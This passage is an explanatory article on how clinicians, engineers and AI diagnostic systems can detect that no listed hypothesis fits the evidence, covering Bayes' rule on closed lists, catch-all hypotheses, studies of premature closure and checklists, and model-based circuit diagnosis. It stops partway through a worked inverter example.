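# How AI systems can notice that no listed explanation fits, and investigate further

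## When the right explanation is not on the list

Diagnosis means finding what explains a set of observations, such as a patient's symptoms or a machine's odd readings. People and computers mostly do this by considering several possible explanations, judging how well each accounts for the observations, and choosing the best. If the true explanation is not on the list, this method still selects one, and can assign it a high probability. Physicians and engineers face this problem, and so do the language models that now answer medical questions and trace faults in software. To handle it, a system has to notice that none of the listed explanations fits, and then do something other than choose one of them.

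### Diagnosis as choice among hypotheses

A *hypothesis* is a candidate explanation specific enough to determine how likely each possible observation would be if it were true. The *hypothesis space* is the set of all explanations a system can currently consider. A *differential* is a clinician's working list of possible diagnoses for a patient.

*Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (National Academies, 2015) describes medical diagnosis as a cycle. Clinicians gather information, interpret it, and form a differential, or list of possible diagnoses, revising the probability of each as results come in. When only one or two remain, they check whether the leading one adequately explains the signs and symptoms, and if the information fits no diagnosis, they keep gathering. The report counts around 13,000 conditions in the ninth edition of the International Classification of Diseases, so a differential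 is always a small selection. *The logic of medical reasoning* puts a creative step, abduction, before any weighing of probabilities. In this step the clinician makes an educated guess about what might have caused the symptoms, and any diagnosis left out of that guess gets no weight later.

Equipment repair has the same structure. In *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems*, Tematelewo (2024) contrasts two ways of diagnosing a machine. In one, engineers model every fault they know about, and the diagnosis is whichever combination of those faults would produce the observed readings. This method can never diagnose a fault that nobody modelled. The other method, consistency-based diagnosis, needs only a model of the machine working correctly. If the readings contradict that model, something has failed, and the diagnosis is the smallest set of parts whose failure would remove the contradiction.

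Tematelewo's example is a network of rain gauges, which dust can clog. A clogged gauge reports zero rain, which is also the most common correct reading. Suppose that two of five gauges report zero for five days while the other three record rain on four of those days. Assuming that one gauge has failed still leaves a contradiction, which disappears if both gauges reporting zero are assumed to have failed. The method uses no model of dust, so it can identify which gauges failed but not why. *Practical Model-Based Diagnosis with Qualitative Possibilistic Uncertainty* (2013) describes a method that gives priority to known faults. When no known fault predicts the noise from a filter, however, it can accept "noisy output" as a new kind of fault, and an expert can then decide whether the new kind is real.

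In software, the list often comes from another program. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared automated diagnosis methods on 90 failures of microservice applications, which consist of many small services calling one another. In one method, DecompRCA, a program picks up to fifteen suspects and a language model ranks them. If the program leaves out the true cause, the ranking cannot include it. In one of the 90 cases, a shopping-cart service could not reach an inventory service. The cart service logged errors, but the inventory service logged none because calls had stopped arriving. Another method, mABC, follows the chain of calls down from the alert. It examined only the calls that each service received, so it skipped the inventory service, which had received none, and identified the cart service as the cause.

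Even a wide search may not produce an explanation that its users believe. In *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses*, Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues (2026) had several language-model analysts propose and rank causes for twelve past incidents with driverless mining trucks. One human expert accepted one of the top three hypotheses in nine incidents, the other in four. The workflow also saves a timeline of what happened, separate from any hypothesis, in case every hypothesis is wrong. Both experts judged that the timeline led the search at least to the right area in eight incidents, including two where neither accepted a hypothesis. Twelve incidents from one company are a small sample, but they suggest that a plain account of the evidence can be useful even when the listed explanations are not.

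### Bayes' rule on a closed list

Probability theory has a standard way to compare hypotheses. Three quantities enter into it:

- The *prior* is the probability of a hypothesis before the new observations.
- The *likelihood* is the probability of those observations if the hypothesis is true.
- The *posterior* is the probability of the hypothesis after the observations.

Bayes' rule connects them. For a hypothesis H and observations E,

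P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E).

The left side is the posterior, and the vertical bar means "given". The denominator P(E) is the overall probability of the observations. If the list is closed, meaning exactly one of the listed hypotheses is assumed to be true, P(E) is the sum of prior times likelihood over the list. Dividing by it makes the posteriors add up to one.

In a hypothetical case, the possible diagnoses listed for a patient are A, B and C, with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. New findings then turn out to be very improbable under all three.

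| Diagnosis | Prior | Likelihood of the findings | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.00001 | 0.0000070 | 88.6% |
| B | 0.2 | 0.000004 | 0.0000008 | 10.1% |
| C | 0.1 | 0.000001 | 0.0000001 | 1.3% |
| Sum | 1.0 | | 0.0000079 | 100% |

Diagnosis A has a posterior probability of about 89 percent, yet only one in 100,000 patients with A would show these findings, and they are even rarer with B or C. A's posterior is high because the three posteriors must sum to one, so any probability B and C lose goes to A. Multiplying all three likelihoods by 10,000, to 0.1, 0.04 and 0.01, would not change the posteriors, because Bayes' rule on a closed list depends on the ratios between the likelihoods, not their absolute size. The 89 percent means that A is probably the answer if the answer is A, B or C, and people easily forget that condition.

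The denominator measures how well the listed diagnoses fit the findings. Here it is 0.0000079, or about one in 127,000. *Information theory and diagnostic reasoning in primary care* (Willis, 2026) distinguishes two measures, both in bits. Entropy is the uncertainty spread over the differential: it is high when several diagnoses look equally plausible and zero when one is certain. Surprisal is how unexpected a finding is, and a finding with a probability of 1 percent has a surprisal of 6.6 bits. In the invented case, entropy falls from 1.16 bits to 0.57, which looks like good progress towards a diagnosis, but the surprisal of the findings, assuming the list is complete, is about 17 bits. A system that tracks only entropy will miss this poor fit.

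However, a tiny likelihood is not enough to reject a hypothesis, because the more detail a record contains, the less probable that exact record is under any diagnosis, including the true one. The likelihood has to be compared with a reference, such as how probable the findings of a typical patient with A would be. If the invented patient's findings are far outside what A, B or C usually produces, the case is one of *misfit*, in which every listed hypothesis explains the observations badly.

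Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, argue that checking a model against the data, and revising it when it fails, falls outside the Bayesian theory of confirmation. They complain that the usual philosophy has encouraged researchers to compare models without checking them. One Bayesian reply, which *Bayesian Double Descent* (2025) takes from the statistician Dennis Lindley under the name "extending the conversation", is to add the new model to the list, give it a prior, and recalculate. This is coherent, and a fourth diagnosis that predicted the findings well could overtake A even from a small prior, but somebody has to think of that diagnosis before it can be added.

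A list can also include a *catch-all hypothesis*, an entry that means "something not listed", though its prior and likelihood are hard to set. Adding this entry may not help much. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), 18 of 70 test cases had no correct diagnosis among the options. When "None of the above" was an option, the language model GPT-6 Luna chose it in 4 of those 18 cases. Another model, Laya, chose it in 9 of them, but also wrongly chose it in 32 of the 52 cases where the correct diagnosis was listed.

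More data does not always reveal that the right explanation is missing. *Learning to Outgrow a Theory* (2026) constructs a case in which a learner keeps picking the experiment that best separates its current hypotheses, but the current theory and the truth happen to predict the same result for that experiment. The learner grows steadily more confident and never runs the experiment that would have shown the theory to be wrong.

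### Five situations that call for different responses

An odd finding or a feeling of being stuck does not show that the list is incomplete, because four other situations can give much the same impression.

Several listed hypotheses may remain plausible. If A and B had come out at 50 and 45 percent, each with a reasonably high likelihood, the list would be fine but the evidence would be too weak to choose between them. The remedy is a question or test that distinguishes them. Willis describes a woman who had been coughing for six months. An X-ray, blood tests and trial treatments had not revealed the cause, and a doctor might well have suspected a rare disease. Asked when the cough varied, she said that exercise and cold air made it worse. That pointed to asthma, which had been on the list of possible diagnoses from the start, and a breathing test confirmed it.

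A needed fact may be missing, which is harder to notice because the findings so far can fit one diagnosis quite well. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (Li, Shung and Stadie, 2026) gives the example of a patient who has been tired for two months and seems iron deficient, until further blood tests reveal celiac disease, an autoimmune condition that impairs iron absorption. The system should get the missing fact before answering.

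The odd observation may be noise, such as when a laboratory swaps two samples, or a one-off exception, such as a patient's harmless peculiarity. Repeating the measurement corrects for noise. A real peculiarity needs only a note in the record, and the rest of the diagnosis does not have to change.

If the true explanation is not listed, repeating tests or choosing more carefully among A, B and C is wasted effort, and the system has to consider other explanations. Willis gives the example of a feverish child with what looks like a viral rash. The clinician notices mottled skin and slow return of blood to the skin of the legs. These signs change the odds among the diagnoses already under consideration, and they may also prompt the clinician to add new ones.

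Telling an exception from a missing explanation can be difficult even in a toy problem. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one with sixteen positions in a row, each labelled 0 or 1, and an 8 percent chance that any observed label is wrong. The learner assumes a threshold rule, under which every position from some point upwards is labelled 1. In one sequence, all the observations fit a threshold at position 4, except that position 15 twice shows a 0. Both labels could be errors, position 15 could be an exception, or the rule could be of a kind the learner has not considered, an interval with 1s only from position 4 to position 14. An exact calculation gives a missing kind of rule a probability of 0.71 and an exception 0.21. The interval and the exception fit the observations equally well but differ on the unseen position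 16, which would be 0 under the interval and 1 under the exception. The calculation was possible only because the researchers had written down every kind of rule in advance, which a doctor or a deployed AI system cannot do.

Lastly, the question may have no answer, or none that the system can reach. Bi and colleagues screened 542 software failures for their dataset and excluded 56 because neither a judge model nor an automatic check could find any trace of the fault in the recorded data. No amount of reasoning over those records would identify the cause. Whether evidence is sufficient can also depend on the system. Li, Shung and Stadie measure sufficiency by how often a given model answers correctly from the evidence, so the same patient file can be enough for one model but not for another. In these cases, the sensible responses are *abstention*, which is declining to answer or act, and *escalation*,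 which is passing the case to a person or a more capable system with an account of what remains unexplained.

The sorting matters for the invented patient because the posterior of 89 percent is equally compatible with a swapped blood sample and a disease that nobody has listed. Repeating the blood test takes little effort, while searching through unlisted diseases may take a lot, so it makes sense to rule out the swap first.

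### From misfit to action

To handle a missing explanation, a system must first detect that none of the listed ones fits. It can fail to signal this, as when it reports A at 89 percent and stops. It can also raise a *false alarm* by signaling a misfit when a listed hypothesis explains the case, as most of Laya's choices of "None of the above" did.

After a system detects that none of the listed hypotheses fits, it has to decide whether to *switch*, which means to stop choosing among them and begin *open-ended investigation*, where it asks, tests or searches without being limited to the list. A system may notice the problem and still not switch. Li, Chen and colleagues found that some language models changed their predictions in response to anomalies but ignored the anomalies when deciding whether to widen the search. Clinicians call a related human failing *premature closure*, which means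 settling on an answer before the evidence supports it and stopping the search there.

A system that does switch can ask questions, produce new explanations, or escalate. For the invented patient, it might ask about recent travel or a new medicine, which it had no reason to raise when considering only A, B and C. Producing new explanations, or *expansion*, means adding a diagnosis D, or a new kind of cause such as poisoning, and testing it against the findings like any other hypothesis. If neither helps, the system can refer the patient to a specialist, with a list of the findings that A, B and C don't explain.

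## Why clinicians stop looking too early, and what helps

A clinician can leave a disease off the differential despite knowing it well. The disease may never have come to mind, perhaps because an earlier idea seemed good enough to end the search. Diagnostic error researchers have studied why clinicians stop too early and whether training or checklists can prevent it.

### Counting the errors

Researchers describe two errors closely related to premature closure, which is settling on an answer too early. *Anchoring* means fixing on one early feature of a case and neglecting the rest. *Search satisficing* means ending the search at the first plausible finding. Hartigan, Brooks and colleagues (2020), in *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine*, give the example of a doctor who finds one fracture on a hand X-ray and does not look for a second. This is a clear case of search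 satisficing, but they use it to illustrate premature closure and anchoring, so the terms overlap.

How often these errors are found depends on who counts them and how. *Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors* (Prakash, Bihari and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 70 recorded sessions in which first-year doctors treated a simulated patient, for example one bleeding internally after surgery. Two trained assessors found search satisficing in 90 percent of the sessions, premature closure in 78.6 percent and anchoring in 75.7 percent. Yet the doctors reached the correct diagnosis in 57 of the 70 sessions. Anchoring was associated with slower diagnosis, so it may well do harm, but these errors cannot be enough on their own to cause a misdiagnosis, because each occurred in most of the sessions where the diagnosis was correct.

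Other methods give quite different results. *Cognitive biases in nursing students' clinical decision-making* reports 166 instances of bias during simulated care, of which 14.5 percent were premature closure and only 2.4 percent search satisficing. All four instances of search satisficing were found in what students said while thinking aloud as they worked, and none in observers' records or the students' later accounts. Kunitomo, Harada and Watari (2022), in *Cognitive biases encountered by physicians in the emergency room*, asked 387 physicians in Japan about their most memorable diagnostic error. The physicians blamed overconfidence in 22.5 percent of cases and anchoring in 11.4 percent. Premature closure was less common than in earlier research, and Kunitomo and colleagues suspect that this is because people remember the cases they struggled with.

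A more basic problem is that people who label biases after the fact hardly agree on which ones are present. Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017), in *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, gave 37 physicians eight case histories and a list of biases, and asked which biases were present. Agreement on individual biases ranged from 0.000 to 0.044, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The physicians named 1.75 biases on average when the ending implied a correct diagnosis, and 3.45 when it implied an error. If knowing that a diagnosis was wrong doubles the number of biases people see, reviews of known errors will exaggerate the role of bias.

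The assessors in the study by Prakash and colleagues agreed well after training with a fixed questionnaire, so consistent labelling of biases is possible. Software can also apply a fixed definition. In *Automated detection of heuristics and biases among pathologists in a computer-based system*, at least one of the measured biases appeared in 51.2 percent of wrong diagnoses, and anchoring appeared in 10.7 percent. The corresponding mental shortcuts also appeared in 21 percent of correct diagnoses, so they were more common in the errors, but about half the errors involved none of the ones measured.

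### What a distracting finding does

An experiment avoids some of these problems because the researchers introduce the source of error themselves. In *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) did this with salient distracting findings, which strongly suggest a disease the patient does not have. They wanted to distinguish between two explanations of how such a finding misleads people. If it makes students weigh two competing diagnoses, distracted students should take longer over a case, whereas if it makes them settle on a diagnosis too early, they should take less time.

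Fifty-eight fourth-year medical students in the United Arab Emirates each diagnosed twelve written cases based on real patients. Each student saw four cases with no distracting finding, four with one at the beginning and four with one at the end, and the researchers randomly assigned which cases appeared in which version. In one case, the distracting finding was a history of prostate cancer in a man with liver cirrhosis, and judges counted "recurrent prostate cancer" as an error linked to it. The history, physical examination and laboratory results appeared on separate screens, so the researchers could time how long students spent on each.

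| Distracting finding | Accuracy (0 to 1) | Share of diagnoses matching the distraction | Seconds per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.490 |
| At the beginning | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.436 |
| At the end | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.463 |

An early distraction cut accuracy by more than half and reading time by 11 percent. Students spent 16 percent less time on the physical examination, which they read after the early distraction. This fits premature closure and counts against the idea of a contest. A late distraction also reduced accuracy, but reading time was not significantly different from undistracted cases. Students can therefore follow a misleading clue without cutting their reading short, so premature closure does not explain all of the errors.

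Al Essa and colleagues think closure results from people's confidence in an early, wrong hypothesis. "The biasing information is the culprit, not premature closure," they write. This is an interpretation, because they measured time, not confidence. They acknowledge that faster reading could instead reflect *confirmation bias*, in which people read on mainly to verify what they already believe. Their instructions may also have enlarged the effect, because they asked students to imagine a busy emergency room, work as quickly as possible and remember that first impressions are often correct.

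In *The stories the data can tell*, a commentary on the experiment, Norman (2026) questions whether the students were biased at all. To a student, the distracting finding is one more piece of clinical information, and it does make the other disease more probable. A program applying Bayes' rule to the same cases would also shift towards the wrong diagnosis. Norman concedes that the program, unlike the students, would give the same answer wherever the finding appeared in the text.

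The experiment does not settle this point. Accuracy was lower with an early distraction than with a late one, but the difference was not significant, and the rates of distraction-related errors were nearly equal. The reading times are harder for Norman to explain, since a student whose calculation uses all the evidence would have no reason to skim the later parts. Still, a student in a hurry might reasonably skim once one answer looks likely.

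Practising physicians are susceptible too. In *Diagnostic Errors Induced by a Wrong a Priori Diagnosis*, a randomised trial with a simulated patient, 20 of 21 physicians in the control group reached the correct diagnosis. Of the 23 who started with a wrong diagnosis of pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, only 15 did, and six kept it as their final diagnosis. The investigators stopped the trial early, at an interim analysis, which can exaggerate an effect. In *Cognitive Frame and Time Pressure as Moderators Of Clinical Reasoning*, the framing of a case affected whether emergency physicians identified the diagnosis of interest, but time pressure did not.

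A doctor's confidence may give little warning that a diagnosis is wrong. *Insights into diagnostic errors in endocrinology* reports a median confidence of 8 out of 10 both for the 60 cases physicians solved and for the 51 they got wrong.

### Many diagnoses, too little testing

A study by Jenny Rudolph, a researcher in medical simulation, suggests that clinicians can fail even when they consider more diagnoses. *The Dynamics of Diagnosing* (Morrison, Rudolph and Carroll, 2008) describes how she put 39 advanced anaesthesia residents, who are doctors in specialist training, through a staged emergency in a fully equipped operating room. The patient was a computer-controlled mannequin representing a 29-year-old woman who needed her appendix removed. Her blood oxygen was falling because mucus had partly blocked the breathing tube. An asthma attack, a collapsed lung and too little muscle relaxant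 were all plausible explanations, but there was evidence against each of them.

Rudolph sorted the residents into four groups based on what they said and did. Stalled residents hardly formed a diagnosis. Fixated residents settled on a plausible but wrong diagnosis and kept returning to it despite contrary signs. The largest group jumped from one diagnosis to another, which Rudolph called "diagnostic vagabonding". Adaptive residents considered several diagnoses and worked through the treatment steps for them. Many of these steps also tested the diagnoses. For instance, if a doctor can pass something down the breathing tube, the tube is not blocked.

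| Group | Residents | Solved the problem | Diagnoses considered (mean) | Treatment steps per diagnosis (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalled | 2 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Fixated | 11 | 0 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Jumping | 17 | 0 | 6.1 | 1.5 |
| Adaptive | 9 | 7 | 5.0 | 3.6 |

The residents who jumped between diagnoses considered the most of them, but none solved the problem. They had long lists but did too little to rule anything out. However, Rudolph used these same behaviours to define the groups, so the last two columns partly repeat how the residents were sorted. A resident who thought of the blocked tube also had good reason to continue with the treatment for it. The study cannot prove that more testing would have helped the others solve the problem, but it does show that considering many diagnoses does not guarantee success.

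Morrison and colleagues then built a computer model of how the same emergency could produce such different behaviour. The simulated doctor starts with a leading diagnosis whose plausibility is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each treatment step takes time and yields new cues, which favour the leading diagnosis if it is right and count against it if it is wrong. While the problem remains unsolved, an alternative diagnosis gains plausibility. If it catches up, it becomes the new leading diagnosis, and the doctor moves to the first treatment step for it.

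The model also contains a feedback loop. As the leading diagnosis becomes more plausible, the doctor gives less weight to new cues. Contrary cues then count less against the diagnosis, so it seems even more plausible, and the doctor gives the next cues even less weight. Bayes' rule has no such loop, because a strong prior can outweigh a contrary finding but does not change how likely that finding is under each diagnosis. If clinicians behave as the model assumes, Norman's defence of the students does not cover what they are doing.

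To test the loop's effect, the researchers made the first three diagnoses wrong and the fourth right, and varied only the loop's strength. With a strong loop, the doctor never abandoned the first diagnosis. With a weak one, the doctor quickly dropped the three wrong diagnoses but also dropped the right one, because the treatment steps had not yet produced enough evidence to support it. With a moderate loop, the doctor held each diagnosis long enough to test it, rejected the first three and kept the fourth. Faster treatment steps could also let a doctor with a weak loop keep the right diagnosis, because the supporting evidence then arrived in time.

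Some stubbornness is therefore useful in the model. The abstract of the later journal version, *The dynamics of action-oriented problem solving*, lists confirmation bias among the things that help, although most researchers treat it as a defect. Morrison and colleagues warn that training people to avoid fixation may make them more likely to jump between diagnoses.

This theory was built to fit one set of 39 residents, and its developers acknowledge that other mechanisms could produce the same behaviour. For example, slowing the supply of new diagnoses also leads to fixation. In the model, the right diagnosis always comes up eventually, so it represents a doctor deciding how long to keep an idea and leaves out the harder case in which the right idea never arrives.

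### Trials of checklists, time-outs and reflection

Most remedies researchers have tested prompt clinicians to reconsider their diagnosis. In a diagnostic time-out, the clinician pauses to re-evaluate the case and consider alternatives. Deliberate reflection, also called guided reflection, is more structured. As *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis* describes it, the physician gives an initial diagnosis, then lists the findings that support it, those that count against it, and those that should be present but are not. The physician then thinks of alternative diagnoses and does the same for each.

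Reviews that pool many studies find modest benefits. *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (2022) began with 29 controlled studies and 2,732 participants. After excluding three studies in which participants had trained with the tool beforehand, it estimated an improvement of 0.20 in Hedges' g (95 percent confidence interval 0.10 to 0.29). Hedges' g is the difference between two group averages divided by the spread of individual scores. A value of 0.20 means, roughly, that a randomly chosen person with a tool would outscore a randomly chosen person without one 56 percent of the time, where 50 percent means no benefit.

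*Interventions to improve diagnostic decision making* gives a larger effect size for guided reflection alone, 0.38 (interval 0.23 to 0.52). In an earlier review, *Dual-process cognitive interventions to enhance diagnostic reasoning*, Lambe, O'Reilly and Kelly (2016) also judged that guided reflection and "cognitive forcing" (rules that make a doctor stop and think analytically) consistently helped.

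The individual trials are less encouraging than these averages. In *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students* (Lambe, Hevey and Kelly, 2018), 186 students diagnosed four written cases. Students who gave only their first impression were right 47 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent for those who reflected on two alternatives and 41 percent for those asked for six. These differences were small enough to be due to chance. The reflecting students listed the right diagnosis 70 to 72 percent of the time, so they often thought of it but didn't choose it. After reflecting, students changed 30 wrong diagnoses to right ones and 40 right ones to wrong. Like Rudolph's jumping residents, they had longer lists but lacked the evidence to choose well from them, although they couldn't order more tests for a written case as they could for a patient.

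Simply slowing down has not worked either. Hartigan and colleagues cite an experiment in which residents who were encouraged to slow down took longer but were no more accurate. Time-outs and reflection had mixed results. In one experiment, conscious deliberation helped residents with complex cases, but medical students did worse under the same conditions. Teaching people about biases also had mixed results. Mental health professionals trained this way made fewer errors on written cases of suspected bipolar disorder in children, but medical students who had learned cognitive forcing strategies made as many errors as before.

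O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, ran a randomised trial of a checklist called SLOW, whose prompts include asking whether one is sure, considering the opposite and thinking of the worst case. Participants who used it solved an average of 2.8 of ten cases, compared with 3.1 for those who did not, and were not significantly slower. The trial is weak evidence in either direction, because about three quarters of the recruits dropped out or gave unusable answers, leaving 76 participants when the design called for about 168. Doctors who tried the checklist in interviews liked it and felt it made them more thoughtful.

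The trial most relevant to missing explanations used a different kind of checklist, a list of possible diagnoses. Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021), in *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, had 90 medical students in Berlin diagnose six simulated patients who were short of breath, choosing freely from 30 tests. Some students received a list of 17 diagnoses and a warning that it might be incomplete. The list included the right answer for only three of the six patients. Another group had no list but had to write down and rank every diagnosis they considered.

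Students were correct 75 percent of the time when the right diagnosis was on the list, compared with 49 percent for students who had no list and no special instructions. Students whose list lacked the right diagnosis were correct 43 percent of the time, and those instructed to write down alternatives were correct 53 percent of the time. Neither 43 nor 53 percent differed significantly from 49 percent.

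Both versions of the list raised students' average confidence, from 59 out of 100 without help to 73 with a complete list and 68 with an incomplete one. The incomplete list made students more confident but not more accurate, and those who had it ran no more tests than anyone else. They spent longer on each case, which suggests that they were working hard, but mostly on the wrong candidates. Kämmer and colleagues point out that no practical checklist can contain every relevant diagnosis.

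### Biased reasoning or missing knowledge

There are two competing explanations for these results. One, the bias account, is that clinicians know enough but reason badly, so they should learn to recognise and resist their biases. Croskerry and Campbell (2021) defend a version of this account in *A Cognitive Autopsy Approach Towards Explaining Diagnostic Failure*. They consider biases a major source of differences in clinical performance and argue that experiments remove the context in which biases operate, so they instead analysed real errors in thirty emergency cases. This keeps the context, but it relies on people judging cases whose outcome they know, and Zwaan and colleagues found inflated counts and almost no agreement under those conditions.

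On the knowledge account, clinicians are susceptible to misleading clues because they do not know enough about the diseases, particularly which findings distinguish similar ones. Al Essa and colleagues favour this view, and Norman sees little evidence that teaching people to recognise biases reduces diagnostic errors.

*‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning* (Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues, 2020) reports the best test. Availability bias is the tendency to favour a diagnosis because it comes easily to mind. First, 91 medical residents in Brazil practised on cases of either jaundice or chronic diarrhoea, listing the findings that distinguish similar diseases and comparing their answers with experts' answers. A week later, they read about a patient with either viral hepatitis or inflammatory bowel disease, then diagnosed new patients, some of whom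 resembled that patient but had a different disease.

On these lookalike cases, residents who had practised on the relevant group of diseases scored 0.40 out of 1, and those who had practised on the other group scored 0.24. All the residents had done the same kind of exercise, so knowledge of the particular diseases can explain the gap, but general practice in reflecting cannot.

The result does not rule out bias, however. The extra practice made no significant difference on cases that did not resemble the earlier patient, so it seems to have protected residents from being misled without making them better diagnosticians in general. Residents without the relevant practice scored 0.17 lower on the lookalike cases than on the others because they had just read about someone else's illness. As Norman says, a distracting finding in a patient's own record is evidence about that patient, but another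 patient's diagnosis is hardly evidence. So bias seems real here, and specific knowledge seems to be a good defence against it. However, the first-year doctors whom Prakash and colleagues studied all knew how the relevant conditions present, and many still anchored.

Clinicians also have to recall what they know at the right moment. The complete checklist in the trial by Kämmer and colleagues gave students only the names of diseases, yet it raised accuracy by 26 percentage points, presumably because many students could recognise a diagnosis they would not have recalled. Neither checklists nor practice helps much when nobody has foreseen the disease. The incomplete checklist did not improve accuracy, and the Brazilian residents gained protection only for the group of diseases they had practised on.

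## Testing whether every listed hypothesis is wrong

Some diagnostic programs store how probable each finding is under each diagnosis, which few clinicians could state. These programs can therefore calculate whether every listed diagnosis fits the findings poorly, even before anyone has thought of a better one. The simplest method adds "something else" to the list and applies Bayes' rule as usual. Its weakness is that somebody has to decide how probable the findings are under "something else".

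### Adding "something else" to the list

For the invented patient, Bayes' rule on the closed list of A, B and C gave A a probability of about 89 percent. Suppose a program adds a catch-all hypothesis with a prior of 0.01 and multiplies the other three priors by 0.99 so that the priors still sum to 1. Suppose also that one in 1,000 patients with an unlisted disease would show these findings.

| Diagnosis | Prior | Likelihood of the findings | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
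|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.693 | 0.00001 | 0.000006930 | 38.9% |
| B | 0.198 | 0.000004 | 0.000000792 | 4.4% |
| C | 0.099 | 0.000001 | 0.000000099 | 0.6% |
| Something else | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.000010000 | 56.1% |
| Sum | 1.000 | | 0.000017821 | 100% |

The probability of the catch-all rises from 1 percent to 56 percent, and that of A falls to 39 percent. A is still 8.75 times as probable as B, because the catch-all lowers the probability of every listed diagnosis by the same fraction. Adding it therefore reduces confidence in the best listed diagnosis without changing which one that is.

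Even theories with priors far below 0.01 can matter, as Fitelson and Thomason (2008) show in *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore even very implausible theories*. They imagine an urn of a million billion balls and 26 theories about it, one for each letter. Under each of the first 25 theories, every ball but one carries that theory's letter, and the remaining ball carries a Z. Under the last theory, every ball carries a Z. The first theory has a prior of about one half, and the priors keep halving down to about 1.5 in 100 million for the last. If someone then draws a Z, the last theory becomes almost certain, and the probability of the first falls below one in a million. Anyone who had dropped the least probable theories to simplify the calculation would still give the first theory a probability of about one half.

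Fitelson and Thomason conclude that people can safely ignore unknown theories only if they are certain that no unknown theory explains the evidence, or if at least one known theory makes the evidence reasonably likely. The invented patient's case meets neither condition. If the likelihoods under A, B and C had been 0.1, 0.04 and 0.01, the posterior probability of a catch-all with the same prior could not have exceeded 11 percent, even if the catch-all had made the findings certain.

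### The likelihood nobody knows

The likelihood of 0.001 for "something else" was made up, and the result depends heavily on it.

| Likelihood under "something else" | Posterior of "something else" | Posterior of A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.2% | 0.7% |
| 0.01 | 92.7% | 6.4% |
| 0.001 | 56.1% | 38.9% |
| 0.0001 | 11.3% | 78.6% |
| 0.00001 | 1.3% | 87.5% |

Changing the prior tenfold would have nearly the same effect, but the prior is easier to estimate. A clinic could count how many past patients turned out to have a disease that was missing from the first differential. The likelihood is harder to estimate because "something else" covers every unlisted disease, including some that would nearly always produce these findings and many that never would.

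Error Statistics' *G.A. Barnard* (2014), a post on a philosophy of statistics blog, reproduces a discussion published in 1962 in which statisticians argued about this. George Barnard objected that probabilities add up to one only if the list is complete, and nobody can list every hypothesis that might explain the data. Leonard Savage replied that a catch-all, "something else", always completes the list. He admitted that the probability of an observation given "something else" was "likely to be particularly vague", but thought the method workable as long as one honestly considers "something else" improbable. Barnard then asked how probable it is that a penny lands heads if "something else" is true. He argued that "something else" fails as a hypothesis because it doesn't give a probability for the data.

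Dennis Lindley, who advised adding new hypotheses as people think of them, thought the objection was irrelevant because a posterior only compares the hypotheses suggested so far. Barnard answered that such posteriors are not comparable with one another. For example, one hospital might give a patient an 89 percent chance of having A after considering three diagnoses, and another might report the same figure after considering forty. Lindley is right about the arithmetic, but a doctor deciding whether to treat for A needs to know how probable A is, and a probability that assumes the list is complete is a poor substitute if the list may well be incomplete.

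Philosophers of science call this gap the problem of *unconceived alternatives*. Scientists have often accepted the best available theory when a better one that nobody had thought of yet would have explained the same evidence. Some philosophers infer that today's scientists are probably in the same position, while others limit the conclusion to certain kinds of theory. If the historical argument works, it supports giving the catch-all hypothesis a prior well above zero, but it doesn't provide the likelihood of any particular observation under that hypothesis.

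The likelihood becomes easier to specify when somebody identifies one of the alternatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic* gives the example of doctors discovering a new disease, which then becomes an explicit hypothesis about the cause of patients' symptoms. Its prior can be taken from the catch-all's, so A, B and C keep theirs, and doctors can study how often the disease produces each symptom. Until somebody identifies an alternative, any number for the catch-all's likelihood is a convention, and the practical question is whether a simple one works well enough.

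### A circuit with unknown faults

Engineers adopted such a convention for electronic circuits. *Diagnosis with Behavioral Modes* (de Kleer and Williams, 1989) describes a program called Sherlock, which gives every component a list of *modes*, or ways it might be behaving. The list contains normal operation, several known faults, and an unknown mode. The unknown mode predicts nothing, so no measurement can contradict it.

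The purpose was to combine the two approaches to machine diagnosis described earlier, one based on known faults and the other on correct behaviour alone. Williams (2004) points out in the lecture slides *Model-based Diagnosis* that a program limited to known faults treats a component as working when none of those faults matches the readings, even if the component has failed in a new way. Programs that modelled only correct behaviour avoided this mistake but treated a light bulb as being as likely to glow while disconnected as to burn out.

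De Kleer and Williams illustrate Sherlock with three inverters in a row. An inverter turns a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0. The first inverter receives a 0, so the three should output 1, 0 and 1 in turn, but the last one outputs 0. Each inverter has a 99 percent chance of working. The first two each have a 0.8 percent chance of being stuck at 1, which means they output 1 whatever the input, and a 0.1 percent chance of being stuck at 0. The third has a different design, with a 0.8 percent chance of being stuck at 0 and a 0.1 percent chance of being stuck at 1. Each also has a 0.1 percent chance of being in its unknown mode.

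To apply Bayes' rule, Sherlock needs the probability of the measured output under each diagnosis. It uses three rules:

- If the diagnosis predicts the output, the probability is 1.
- If the diagnosis contradicts the output, the probability is 0.
- If the diagnosis does neither, the probability is 1/m, where m is the number of values the output could have. In a digital circuit m is 2, so the probability is one half.

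| Diagnosis | Prior of the fault | Probability of output 0 | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second inverter stuck at 1 | 0.008 | 1 | 43.2% |
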